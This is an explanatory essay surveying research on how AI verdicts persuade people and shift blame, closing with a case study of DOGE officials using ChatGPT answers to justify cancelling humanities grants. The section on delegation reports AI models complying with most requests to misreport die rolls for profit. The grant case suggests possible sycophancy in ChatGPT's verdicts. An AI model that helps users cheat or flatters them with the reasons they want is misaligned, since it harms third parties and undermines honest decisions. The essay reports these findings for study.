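*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the same result in live conversations. A chatbot talked to 1,500 British adults and argued for a policy, and support rose by 12.6 points without an AI label and 13.1 points with one. The label could hardly have mattered, because at least 98% of people in every group realised they were talking to a chatbot.

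*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes several other studies in which people rated the same text as less persuasive, or its source as less competent, when they thought an AI had written it. In one, participants rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use or share the advice. People's opinions of AI-written text are therefore a poor guide to how much it influences them.

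The label seems to matter more when the argument is bad. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice merely because it is traditional. Each participant saw the same label, or none, on every comment:

| Label on the comments | Average rating of fallacious comments |
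|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

Sound comments got similar ratings under every label, so the human labels made people lenient towards bad reasoning, rather than the AI label making them unusually harsh. People in the two "human" groups also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less carefully. Oddly, unlabelled comments did worst, though most people would presumably assume a person had written a comment on a news site. The participants had just read an introduction to logical fallacies, so they may have been more alert than people scrolling through a thread.

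If the result carries over to real arguments, someone with a weak argument from a chatbot would be more persuasive if they passed it off as their own. Crediting the chatbot is more honest and may make others examine the reasoning more closely.

### What the reasons add

Costello and others found that a conversation with an AI could substantially reduce people's belief in a conspiracy theory. *Just the Facts* (2026) varied these conversations one feature at a time to find out which features mattered. Framing the exchange as a debate made no detectable difference, and belief still fell by about 12 points. The change that clearly mattered was making the AI persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) reports earlier work in which the effect disappeared when the AI offered no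 counterevidence. Knowing that an AI disagreed with them did little to move people who already had reasons for their belief.

People change their minds more readily when they have less invested in the question. Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, asked 300 Americans to rate ten statements about health from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). The participants then saw verdicts from a supposed AI fact-checker, which were wrong half the time, and rated the statements again. Some saw only a sentence saying the statement was likely true or false. Others also saw a plausible explanation by ChatGPT, or a poor one that might discuss cats when the statement was about humans.

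Depending on the statement, between 43% and 67% of people moved towards a verdict given without an explanation. Poor explanations worked about as well as none, even though 42% of the people who saw them complained about their quality. Averaged over the ten statements, a verdict alone moved people by about 2.7 points, and a plausible explanation added roughly another 2.0. Sergeeva and colleagues conclude that the quality of the explanation matters much less than getting advice at all, but their figures suggest the two are closer in importance.

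Plausible explanations also misled people more than the bare verdict did when the verdict was wrong. Before the advice, most participants were right about three of the five statements on which the system would mislead them. Plausible explanations reversed all three majorities, while the bare verdict reversed none. The experiment had no group that rated the statements twice without advice, so some people may have changed their ratings just because they reconsidered. Participants also had little reason to care about being right.

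Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), giving people information about an issue was among the most effective ways for an AI to change attitudes, but the least effective for changing behaviour such as signing a petition. Someone who cites a chatbot may therefore need different things from it depending on whether they want agreement or action.

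### Moral verdicts with and without reasons

Two experiments on moral questions had conflicting results on whether a verdict needs reasons to influence people. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 Americans whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, some participants read a transcript of somebody asking ChatGPT about sacrificing one person to save five. ChatGPT's answer was either for or against the sacrifice, and appeared with or without its supporting argument. Others read the same words attributed to a "moral advisor".

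| Source and form of the advice | Thought pushing was right, after advice to do it | Thought pushing was right, after advice not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice made a very large difference, but its argument and source did not. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful choice welcome any advice that lets them escape it, and find reasons for their judgment afterwards.

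Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons mattered a great deal. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas. One group first heard recorded answers in a robotic voice, which were presented as coming from an AI. A second group heard the same kind of answers with a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. A third joined a video call in which six actors, posing as participants, all gave the same answer. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the answers went against what most people consider right.

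Bare AI answers produced the least conformity. AI answers with reasons produced considerably more, and their effect did not differ significantly from that of the human majority. With only about 40 people in each group, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference between those two. The paper also doesn't report how the bare answers compared with no advice at all, so their effect may have been small or nil. Its conformity score is hard to follow because it counts closeness to the control group's answers as conformity, even though the scripted answers were supposed to contradict the control group's.

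The results might conflict because Krügel's participants saw one answer from ChatGPT, while Venerina's heard a dozen objectionable ones from the same machine. In interviews, people who had heard the bare answers called it a "soulless machine" or said it needed more training. They may have lost confidence in it for the same reason as Dietvorst's participants, who had watched a model make mistakes. A short justification could make a strange answer look like a considered position instead of a malfunction. Krügel's experiment also took place in May 2023, when ChatGPT was still new to most people.

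### When good-sounding reasons are wrong

Reasons are useful to an audience only if they help it reject bad verdicts as well as accept good ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested this with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and a model that got 60% of them right. People who saw only the model's answers scored 48.5%. Those who also saw explanations written by a language model scored 72.5%, better than the model. This second group agreed with 89.2% of the model's correct answers, but reached the right answer in only 47.5% of the cases where it was wrong.

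In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against documents. An AI explanation made them faster, but they trusted it too much and became less accurate. Showing them relevant passages from the document made them faster without reducing their accuracy. The tasks probably explain much of the difference from the LSAT result. Someone can check a logical argument by reading it carefully, but they need to see the document to check an explanation of what it says.

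For factual disputes, a quotation from the original source is safer than an explanation of why the chatbot is right. People also seem to want the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that participants using an AI fact-checker cared most about the evidence, whether or not they also had an explanation. They engaged with sources much more when the evidence appeared beside the answer than when they were given the usual links. Most of Grok's fact-checks on X don't name a source.

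### Officials and professionals

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other available information contradicts it. For example, a doctor might report a tumour because software flagged one, even though she can see that the scan looks normal. Giving an accurate model more weight than a less accurate person is not automation bias.

Gaube and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave doctors advice about chest X-rays, some of it wrong. Human experts had produced all the advice, but some of the doctors saw it labelled as coming from an AI. According to *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, while physicians with less expertise in the task did not. Despite their scepticism, 27.54% of the radiologists still followed incorrect advice, as Sergeeva and colleagues note. Wrong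 advice reduced the doctors' accuracy whichever label it had, so the experiment is better evidence that bad advice sways doctors in general than that they defer especially to machines.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) reached a similar conclusion about public decisions. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands that compared an algorithm's prediction with an identical one from a human expert. They didn't find that people followed the algorithm more than the expert in the first experiment (605 people), the second (904 people) or the third (1,345 civil servants).

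Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice only when it fits one's existing views. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about a social group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment showed no such pattern. That experiment took place soon after a national scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in handling childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the failure to replicate could also mean that the effect is weaker or less general than it appeared in the second experiment.

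Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found a related pattern in *‘Just Like I Thought’*, an experiment with Dutch police officers and a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional judgment, and explanations did not increase their trust. The study concerned agreement with an officer's judgment of a case, not with a stereotype. Some of the officers' resistance to recommendations they disagreed with could have been well founded.

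Selective adherence matters when an organisation cites an AI to justify a decision. If officials overrule the system when they disagree with it and mention it when they agree, it will appear to support nearly every decision in which they cite it. This skews the evidence just as showing only the favourable screenshot does, and the officials may not realise they are doing it.

### When an opponent quotes the verdict

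None of these experiments tests the typical case in a dispute, where someone hears an AI's verdict from an opponent who chose to quote it. Most participants in the advice studies got a recommendation from researchers, had no adversary, and could change their minds without losing face. Krügel's participants read someone else's exchange with ChatGPT, which resembles being shown a screenshot, but they had no dispute with the person who had asked the question.

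The closest evidence on how people respond to a source with a stake in the outcome comes from the rest of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. All participants knew that the chatbot's messages came from a campaign promoting the policy. One group also saw the chatbot's instructions, which told it what position to argue for, how to persuade people, and to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Support rose by only 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the others. People in this group also argued back more in their own minds and thought worse of the campaign's methods.

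A quoted verdict does not necessarily lose half its force too, because some of the drop may have been a reaction to the instruction to hide the goal, which has no counterpart when Musk posts a screenshot against Altman. People in an argument also know from the start that their opponent wants to persuade them. But the chatbot still swayed people who had read its instructions, so a verdict with good reasons could presumably have some effect even when an opponent quotes it.

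An opponent who quotes a verdict also puts social pressure on the listener, which an AI alone seems to exert only weakly. In Venerina and colleagues' human-majority group, 56% of the answers people gave aloud differed from the ones they wrote privately. With the AI, the figure was below 3%, whether or not the AI gave reasons. When a husband says "ChatGPT agrees with me", his wife may therefore concede to end the quarrel without believing the verdict. A listener could equally be persuaded in private but refuse to admit it in front of an audience.

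The audience may be easier to persuade because it has less to lose by changing its mind. It also has good reason to be suspicious, because the person quoting the verdict may have asked several times or worded the question to get a favourable answer. In the earlier calculation, an unreported choice among five attempts reduced a verdict's likelihood ratio from 4 to about 1.5. These experiments can't show whether audiences discount verdicts by anything like that much. To find out, researchers would have to show people the same answer either as a reply to their own question or as a screenshot from one side of a dispute, then measure what opponents and onlookers privately believed.

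## Whether following a machine's advice reduces blame

People who cite an AI's verdict often want protection from blame as well as agreement. A manager who turns down an applicant, or an official who cancels a grant, can say afterwards that the machine recommended it. Critics of algorithms in government worry that decision-makers feel less responsible when a machine has advised them, that other people blame them less, and that they consult machines for this reason. Any of these three claims could be true without the others. For example, someone might consult a machine to avoid blame and be blamed anyway, or might feel less responsible while everyone else blames them as much as ever.

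### A small discount for taking bad advice

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, measured blame by letting people pay to punish someone. First, 51 people and GPT-4 wrote advice about an investment choice. Then 60 decision-makers, most of whom had read some of this advice, chose either to keep 100 points or to keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offsetting charity. Finally, 633 Americans judged every combination of advice and choice. For each combination, they could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and the decision-maker lost three points for every point spent. Each 100 points was worth £4, but the researchers carried out only one decision from each of a randomly chosen tenth of the judges.

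| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| AI advised being selfish | 4.33 |
| Human advised being selfish | 4.35 |
| AI advised being generous | 6.03 |
| Human advised being generous | 6.21 |

Selfish advice reduced the average penalty by about a fifth, from 65p to 52p out of earnings of £4, whichever adviser gave it. The experiment was large enough that punishment under the two selfish advisers probably differed by no more than about a third of a point.

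The judges also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). When someone had followed selfish advice, the average was 35.7 for an AI adviser and 37.8 for a human one. The judges therefore held the decision-maker slightly more responsible when the adviser was an AI, but did not punish the decision-maker more. The gap may have been too small to affect what they were willing to pay. The wording could also have mattered, because the responsibility question asked about both parties and the punishment question only about one. Leib and colleagues had not planned the responsibility analysis in advance, so the two-point difference is weak evidence.

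Part of the reduction in punishment seems to be a reward for following advice of any kind. The judges spent half a point less on punishing people who gave to charity as advised than on those who did so against advice. For selfish choices the gap was 1.8 points, so most of the reduction must have another cause, presumably that selfish advice made the choice look less like the person's own idea.

Citing a machine's advice in one's own defence may reduce blame less than the research suggests. The participants who judged blame heard about the advice from the researchers, and the decision-makers had not asked for it. People who cite advice to defend themselves have usually chosen the system and worded the question, and may be mentioning the answer only because things went wrong. The excuse doesn't clear people in court. Leib and colleagues mention American lawyers who relied on AI tools and received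 fines of between $1,000 and $15,000.

### When the other team member is an AI

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, seem at first to have found the reverse. Their 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that processed loans at a bank. One member was human, and the other was either an AI system or a second employee. An internal investigation blamed the team for an error, but the story didn't show which member had caused it. Participants then divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more for the first human.

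| Whose team, and what went wrong | Paired with an AI | Paired with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own, discriminatory lending (experiment 1) | 48 | 41 |
| Someone else's, falsified client finances | 65 | 51 |
| Someone else's, wrong file numbers | 65 | 54 |
| Participant's own, loans too large to repay | 59 | 48 |
| Someone else's, discriminatory lending (experiment 4) | 64 | 55 |
| Participant's own, discriminatory lending (experiment 4) | 56 | 45 |

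The human got between 7 and 14 more points when the partner was an AI. The standardised effects ranged from small (0.24 standard deviations) to fairly large (0.71). They appeared even when participants judged themselves, which is surprising because people usually try to avoid blame. Still, participants in the first experiment assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is autonomy, or how free each member was to act on their own judgment. People see an AI as working within limits that others set, so they assume the human had discretion and could have questioned or overruled it. In the experiment with the falsified finances and wrong file numbers, participants' ratings of each member's autonomy statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect. Their ratings of how much of a mind the partner had did not explain it. The evidence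 that autonomy is the cause is only suggestive, because participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility. Someone who had already blamed the human might have rated the human as more autonomous to match.

A simpler explanation is that many people don't think software can deserve blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people's reactions to a machine that caused harm depended on whether they thought blaming it was appropriate. Anyone who thinks it isn't can hold only the human team member responsible. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split of blame as the correct answer because the story incriminated neither side, but that assumes a loan-processing system can bear half the responsibility for discrimination.

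The two sets of results mostly don't conflict. In both, people held the human somewhat more responsible when the other party was an AI than when it was a person, by 2 points in the advice experiment and by 7 to 14 in the bank scenarios. The larger gap in the bank scenarios makes sense, because participants there had to guess who was at fault, while Leib's judges knew exactly who had made the selfish choice. The two papers also used different baselines. Nobody in the bank scenarios worked alone, so those results show that less blame shifts to an AI than to a human colleague, not that none does. In Leib's experiment, some people had no adviser, and those who followed selfish AI advice were blamed slightly less than they were.

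Nyilasy and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that their effect might reverse if an AI had broad authority or if the human had to follow strict procedures. If they are right, a clerk whose employer makes her follow a system's recommendations can expect more sympathy than someone who chose a chatbot and wrote the prompt.

### Judges who follow an algorithm

Public officials may not get any less blame for following a machine's advice. In survey experiments in 2021 and 2022, Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Depending on the version, the judge had decided alone or after advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Legal scholars had predicted that judges would get less blame if they agreed with the algorithm and more if they overruled it.

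The first round, with 2,765 people, contradicted the prediction about agreement. Judges who followed the algorithm got more blame than those who decided alone, by about 9% of the scale. Those who overruled it also got more, by about 6%. The effects of advice from an algorithm and from a probation officer did not differ significantly. In a second round, with 1,423 people, the differences were in the same direction but smaller, and could have been due to chance. The safest conclusion is that the algorithm's advice did not reduce the blame judges received.

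Respondents blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. The responsibility scales in the other two papers couldn't have detected this, because giving a point to one party meant taking it from the other. Many respondents thought the judge should have relied more on their own judgment, and one commented that judges "hold the office". On this view, a judge who says that the algorithm recommended probation is admitting a further fault, that of relying too little on their own judgment.

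In other experiments, which presented biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, people did hold the human decision-maker less responsible if an AI had contributed, to about the same extent as if a human adviser had. This reduction in blame can't depend only on whether the decision-maker holds public office, since some of these cases were also set in courts. Observers might excuse someone more readily for failing to notice a system's bias than for releasing a dangerous driver, which could explain the difference. Across the experiments, though, advice from a machine protected the decision-maker's reputation about as much as advice from a person.

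### Doctors who overrule an AI

A doctor who disagrees with an AI and turns out to be wrong can face considerable consequences. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one of its two cases, a stroke patient sued a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the patient's brain.

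| What the jurors heard about AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears were wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist benefited only slightly when the AI agreed with them, but when it disagreed, the share of jurors who sided with the patient rose by almost 20 points. Some of this is reasonable, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning has had a chance to avoid the mistake that one working alone never had. But all the jurors knew that the patient really had been bleeding. They weren't judging the many cases in which a doctor rightly ignores a false alarm, because those don't lead to lawsuits. A doctor who worries about being sued therefore has a reason to follow the AI even when she doubts it, in addition to any automation bias.

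Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist more than the AI's agreement did on its own. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and sympathize more with a doctor who contradicted it once they know it doesn't. But the one-third figure comes from a case in which the radiologist and the AI agreed. There, the error rate may have helped the radiologist by showing that even good systems miss some bleeds.

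An AI may recommend treatment that most doctors wouldn't give. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a case in which the AI recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. According to Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, the American experiments suggest that jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's advice. Legal scholars had argued the opposite, that doctors who followed unusual recommendations would be more exposed to malpractice claims. Tacconelli and colleagues' own randomised trial extends the question to countries where court-appointed experts assess liability, and the paper's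 title indicates that following the advice can reduce liability there too.

Jurors may also care how the doctor used the system. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up by the brain-bleed team, tested with 282 participants whether the radiologist's own behaviour affected perceived liability. It concluded that changing the workflow can lower the malpractice risk. This fits the complaint about judges who seemed to have stopped thinking for themselves.

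### What decision-makers feel

There is less evidence on how responsible people feel after following a machine's advice. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) used a task in which participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, so they could lie for money without being caught. The plan was to recruit 1,800 people and divide them among nine conditions, which varied the advice they read before reporting. AI advice that encouraged dishonesty led people to lie more. Leib and colleagues, who cite this work, say participants felt that they shared responsibility with the adviser to the same degree whether it was an AI or a human. People can evidently feel that they share responsibility for wrongdoing with an AI, although this result compares an AI adviser with a human one, not with having no adviser.

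Regret shows a different pattern. In *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025), 245 people in the UK imagined being new at a consulting firm and unsure how to write a market analysis. In the story, they saw whether their colleagues or manager normally used a senior analyst or an AI tool, then got help from one of the two. The client later complained about the report, and participants rated their regret on a five-point scale.

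Using the AI increased regret by 0.89 points on average, while going against the firm's usual practice added only 0.25. The AI's effect also depended on the usual practice. Regret was 1.14 points higher among people who had used the AI than among those who had asked the analyst when everyone else consulted the analyst, and 0.62 points higher when AI was the norm. Whether the norm came from colleagues or the manager made no significant difference.

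Regret doesn't always mean feeling responsible, since a participant might regret using the AI only because the analyst would probably have written a better report. But in their written answers, participants blamed the technology less than they blamed the human expert. Some said the expert was at fault, a theme that stood out when the firm normally used AI and the employee had asked the analyst instead. It is easier to feel let down by a senior colleague, who was supposed to know better, than by a chatbot that the employee decided to try. If AI use becomes routine in a workplace, following its advice may bring less regret because fewer people will wonder why the employee didn't ask a person.

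### Whether people go looking for cover

If people wanted advice mainly to share the blame, a human adviser would often be a better choice than a machine. Leib and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred human advice to an algorithm's. Kornowicz and colleagues cite earlier research proposing that people sometimes favour human advisers because a human can take the blame. But they also cite work suggesting that some decision-makers delegate to algorithms to avoid blame.

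Evidence from real decisions is hard to interpret. In Kentucky, Albright found that a lenient recommendation from a risk-assessment algorithm made judges about 50% more likely to make a lenient bail decision in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect to be blamed less for a release that goes wrong if they followed the recommendation. If so, the drunk-driver experiment implies that they may be mistaken about how the public assigns blame. However, the judges may also have found the recommendation informative, or have been thinking of their colleagues' reactions rather than voters'.

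Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied a related temptation, which is getting a machine to do something without quite telling it to. Their participants saw ten die rolls and earned more by reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report them, and gave it instructions in one of three ways:

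- **Rules:** they specified what the machine should report for each possible roll.
- **Examples:** they picked one of three sets of data to train it on, of which one was honest and two contained cheating.
- **Goals:** they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% with rules, 50% with examples and 15% with the dial. The results were nearly identical in two experiments, with 597 and 801 people. Köbis and colleagues attribute the decline to how easily each method lets people cheat without feeling dishonest. Writing "if the roll is 2, report 6" forces people to see that they are cheating, whereas turning a dial towards profit lets them tell themselves that they only set a goal. The methods also differed in other ways. For example, choosing at random among the three data sets would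 have produced only 33% honesty.

In the larger experiment, participants could delegate or report for themselves. About half delegated whichever method was available, although the researchers had expected more to do so when the method offered an excuse. So there was no sign that people chose the machine for the excuse it offered, although those who delegated took advantage of it.

The effect was weaker when people gave instructions in words, as chatbot users do. In a test where 390 people wrote instructions for both human and machine agents, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the writers' own account, with no significant difference between the two. Human agents often refused to cheat fully even though they would have earned more by complying, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The most effective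 remedy was adding an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the instructions, but this required knowing in advance what the cheating would look like. All four models are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

The die-roll results suggest, but don't show, how this might work with verdicts. An official who wants a reason to reject an application may get one by vaguely asking a chatbot to "assess the weaknesses", without having to admit to wanting it. A human assistant might object to the request or remember it later.

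### The moral crumple zone

In all of these experiments, somebody had made a choice or could plausibly have prevented the error. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in which the person blamed had much less control. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A *moral* crumple zone is a person who absorbs the moral and legal responsibility when a complex automated system fails, which protects the system's reputation. This is the opposite of deflection, because the blame falls on the nearest human instead of moving from a human to a machine.

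Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed the accident on human error. But a valve had jammed open, and no instrument directly showed the level of cooling water in the steam generators. The readings the operators did have wrongly suggested there was too much water. The plant's managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and told workers to cut corners on valve tests. As Elish accepts, the operators did make mistakes, but focusing on them hid the decisions of the people who had designed and run the plant.

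The same mismatch between control and responsibility can arise with newer systems. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. When Elish was writing, the driver faced possible criminal charges. Three cases can't show how often this happens, and Elish chose them to illustrate the idea. But the bank experiments suggest a possible explanation. If people assume a human working with a machine was free to overrule it, they will blame an operator who in practice had neither the time nor the information to do so.

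A machine's advice is therefore most likely to reduce someone's blame when observers know that it pushed them towards the bad choice and don't think that deciding was their special duty. The human is more likely to become a "crumple zone" and absorb the blame when nobody can tell who caused the error, when the human ignored the machine's warning, or when the people describing what happened have an interest in protecting the system.

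An organisation can use an algorithm to justify its decisions while leaving its staff responsible for them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes how Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support jobseekers receive. The agency praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when the public objected, it called the output a "second opinion" for a human to review. This lets an agency and its supplier take credit when the system works and blame the caseworker when it doesn't. Citing the algorithm can't help the caseworker much, because her employer has already said that the decision was hers.

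## How officials used ChatGPT's answers to justify cancelling grants

In early April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and similar subjects. PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026) put their value at more than $100 million. For hundreds of these grants, the reason on file was a sentence or two written by ChatGPT. When grant recipients sued, Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan had to decide whether those sentences counted as the government's own.

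The case began as a disagreement between the agency's staff, who had already reviewed the grants, and two officials of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in 2025 to cut federal spending. The officials wanted to cancel far more grants than the staff's review could justify.

### A second opinion on grants that staff had cleared

Outside experts, staff and an advisory council review applications before the agency's chair decides on them. The agency rarely cancels a grant after that. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) cites Adam Wolfson, a senior official who could recall only "a couple" of cancellations in roughly two decades, involving recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

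In January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection with those subjects. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), they rated 1,162 grants "N/A", meaning they saw no risk.

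The DOGE officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, first met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Neither had worked in government before that year. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality" and sorted the results under headings including "Craziest Grants". He then took the staff's ratings and marked every grant they had flagged as involving DEI. He gave ChatGPT the 1,162 grants they had cleared.

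ChatGPT could therefore add grants to the list but not remove any. Nobody asked it whether the staff had flagged a grant by mistake. The process was much like asking a chatbot again after an unwelcome answer and keeping only the answers you like, except that the unwelcome answer came from the agency's staff.

Fox's prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and was followed by the short description of the grant from the staff's spreadsheet. He told ChatGPT to respond factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and then explaining briefly. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. He did not give ChatGPT the grant applications, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read them.

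The question put to ChatGPT also differed from the one the staff had answered. According to the plaintiffs, the staff had looked for grants that *promoted* DEI. The president's order was about funding to "provide or advance" it. A history of segregation relates to diversity in some sense whether or not it promotes DEI. So a "Yes" from ChatGPT didn't necessarily mean the staff had been wrong, although Fox treated it that way in the spreadsheet.

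Asking for the verdict before the explanation made things worse. A language model produces its text in order, so unless it reasons before answering, its explanation comes too late to affect the verdict and is written to continue a text that already says "Yes."

Two of the results show the range:

- **The Colfax Massacre:** ChatGPT said yes to a documentary about this attack on Black people in Louisiana after the Civil War, because the event "significantly impacted Black civil rights".
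- **Plastics:** it also said yes to a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to change their building codes and waste programmes. The explanation merely summarised the project and added "#DEI".

The first answer is defensible if "relate at all" is taken literally, but the second isn't defensible under any usual meaning of DEI. The second is also nearly 180 characters long and opens with "This description", a phrase the plaintiffs say the prompt prohibited. Either ChatGPT ignored two instructions or Fox used more than one version of the prompt.

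McMahon thought it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them to please him. Nobody tested for such sycophancy, and a vague question with a very low threshold would produce many bad answers without it. ChatGPT also did not agree every time. It answered no for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss war literature, on the ground that it "focuses on veterans", but yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans.

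### How the answers became official reasons

Fox pasted ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale". For grants that staff had flagged, the same column read "NEH identified DEI involvement". The combined spreadsheet listed 1,057 grants as DEI, and Fox sent it to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman.

McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written any of it. Musk had wanted everyone to know that his one-name answer came from ChatGPT, because he was quoting it to show that the judgment wasn't his own. Fox's spreadsheet did not name ChatGPT, so a reader would naturally take the explanations for an official's reasoning. In Nahar and colleagues' labelling experiment, people rated fallacious comments more favourably when they thought a person had written them, so leaving out the source may have made the weaker explanations more convincing.

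McDonald still objected. On 1 April he emailed Fox to defend the grants that staff had rated "N/A", calling them "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". He argued that the agency had no justification for cancelling a grant if the stated rationale showed no DEI component. This was a sensible way to challenge a verdict of unknown origin, because someone could check whether the explanation supported the "Yes" without knowing who or what had produced it.

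Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox "both rejected" the recommendation. McDonald had conceded in the same email that the decision was theirs. When lawyers later showed McDonald examples from the spreadsheet, he said that some of the rationales did not identify anything to do with DEI and that one mischaracterised the grant. He also said that he didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to cancel.

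The recipients never saw the rationales. DOGE sent them near-identical letters under McDonald's name, which DOGE personnel had typed in. One version said that the grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and that funds were being redirected to further the president's agenda. The letter did not mention DEI, so a historian of plastics could not reply that the project had nothing to do with it.

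### Did the verdicts decide anything?

Fox and Cavanaugh also went through about 400 grants from the Biden years that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. According to the American Council of Learned Societies and its fellow plaintiffs, Fox and Cavanaugh presumed these grants were wasteful and marked them for cancellation unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. One of the grants was for teaching about the Holocaust at a Catholic university. McDonald did not consider it DEI or a waste of money.

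Only about 40 grants survived, many of them for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. Cavanaugh confirmed that grants related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep, so DOGE presumably cancelled all the flagged grants and roughly nine in ten of the others.

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much difference ChatGPT made. If the 400 unflagged grants all came from the 1,162 that staff had cleared, ChatGPT answered no for about a third of those and yes for the other 760 or so. If it had answered no for all of them, and DOGE had spared the same one in ten, about 76 more grants would have survived. On this estimate, ChatGPT's answers led to the cancellation of dozens of grants and supplied a reason for cancelling several hundred others that DOGE would have cancelled anyway.

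The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The grants that ChatGPT flagged may have been less likely to survive than the others, since Fox regarded any grant about a particular minority group as DEI. But DOGE might have spared a larger share if its lists had looked different. Wolfson first understood the review to be about DEI, but said Fox and Cavanaugh later made clear that it covered anything outside the administration's priorities. ChatGPT's answers may well have mattered a good deal in mid-March, when the officials were looking for DEI, and much less by April, when they were cancelling nearly everything.

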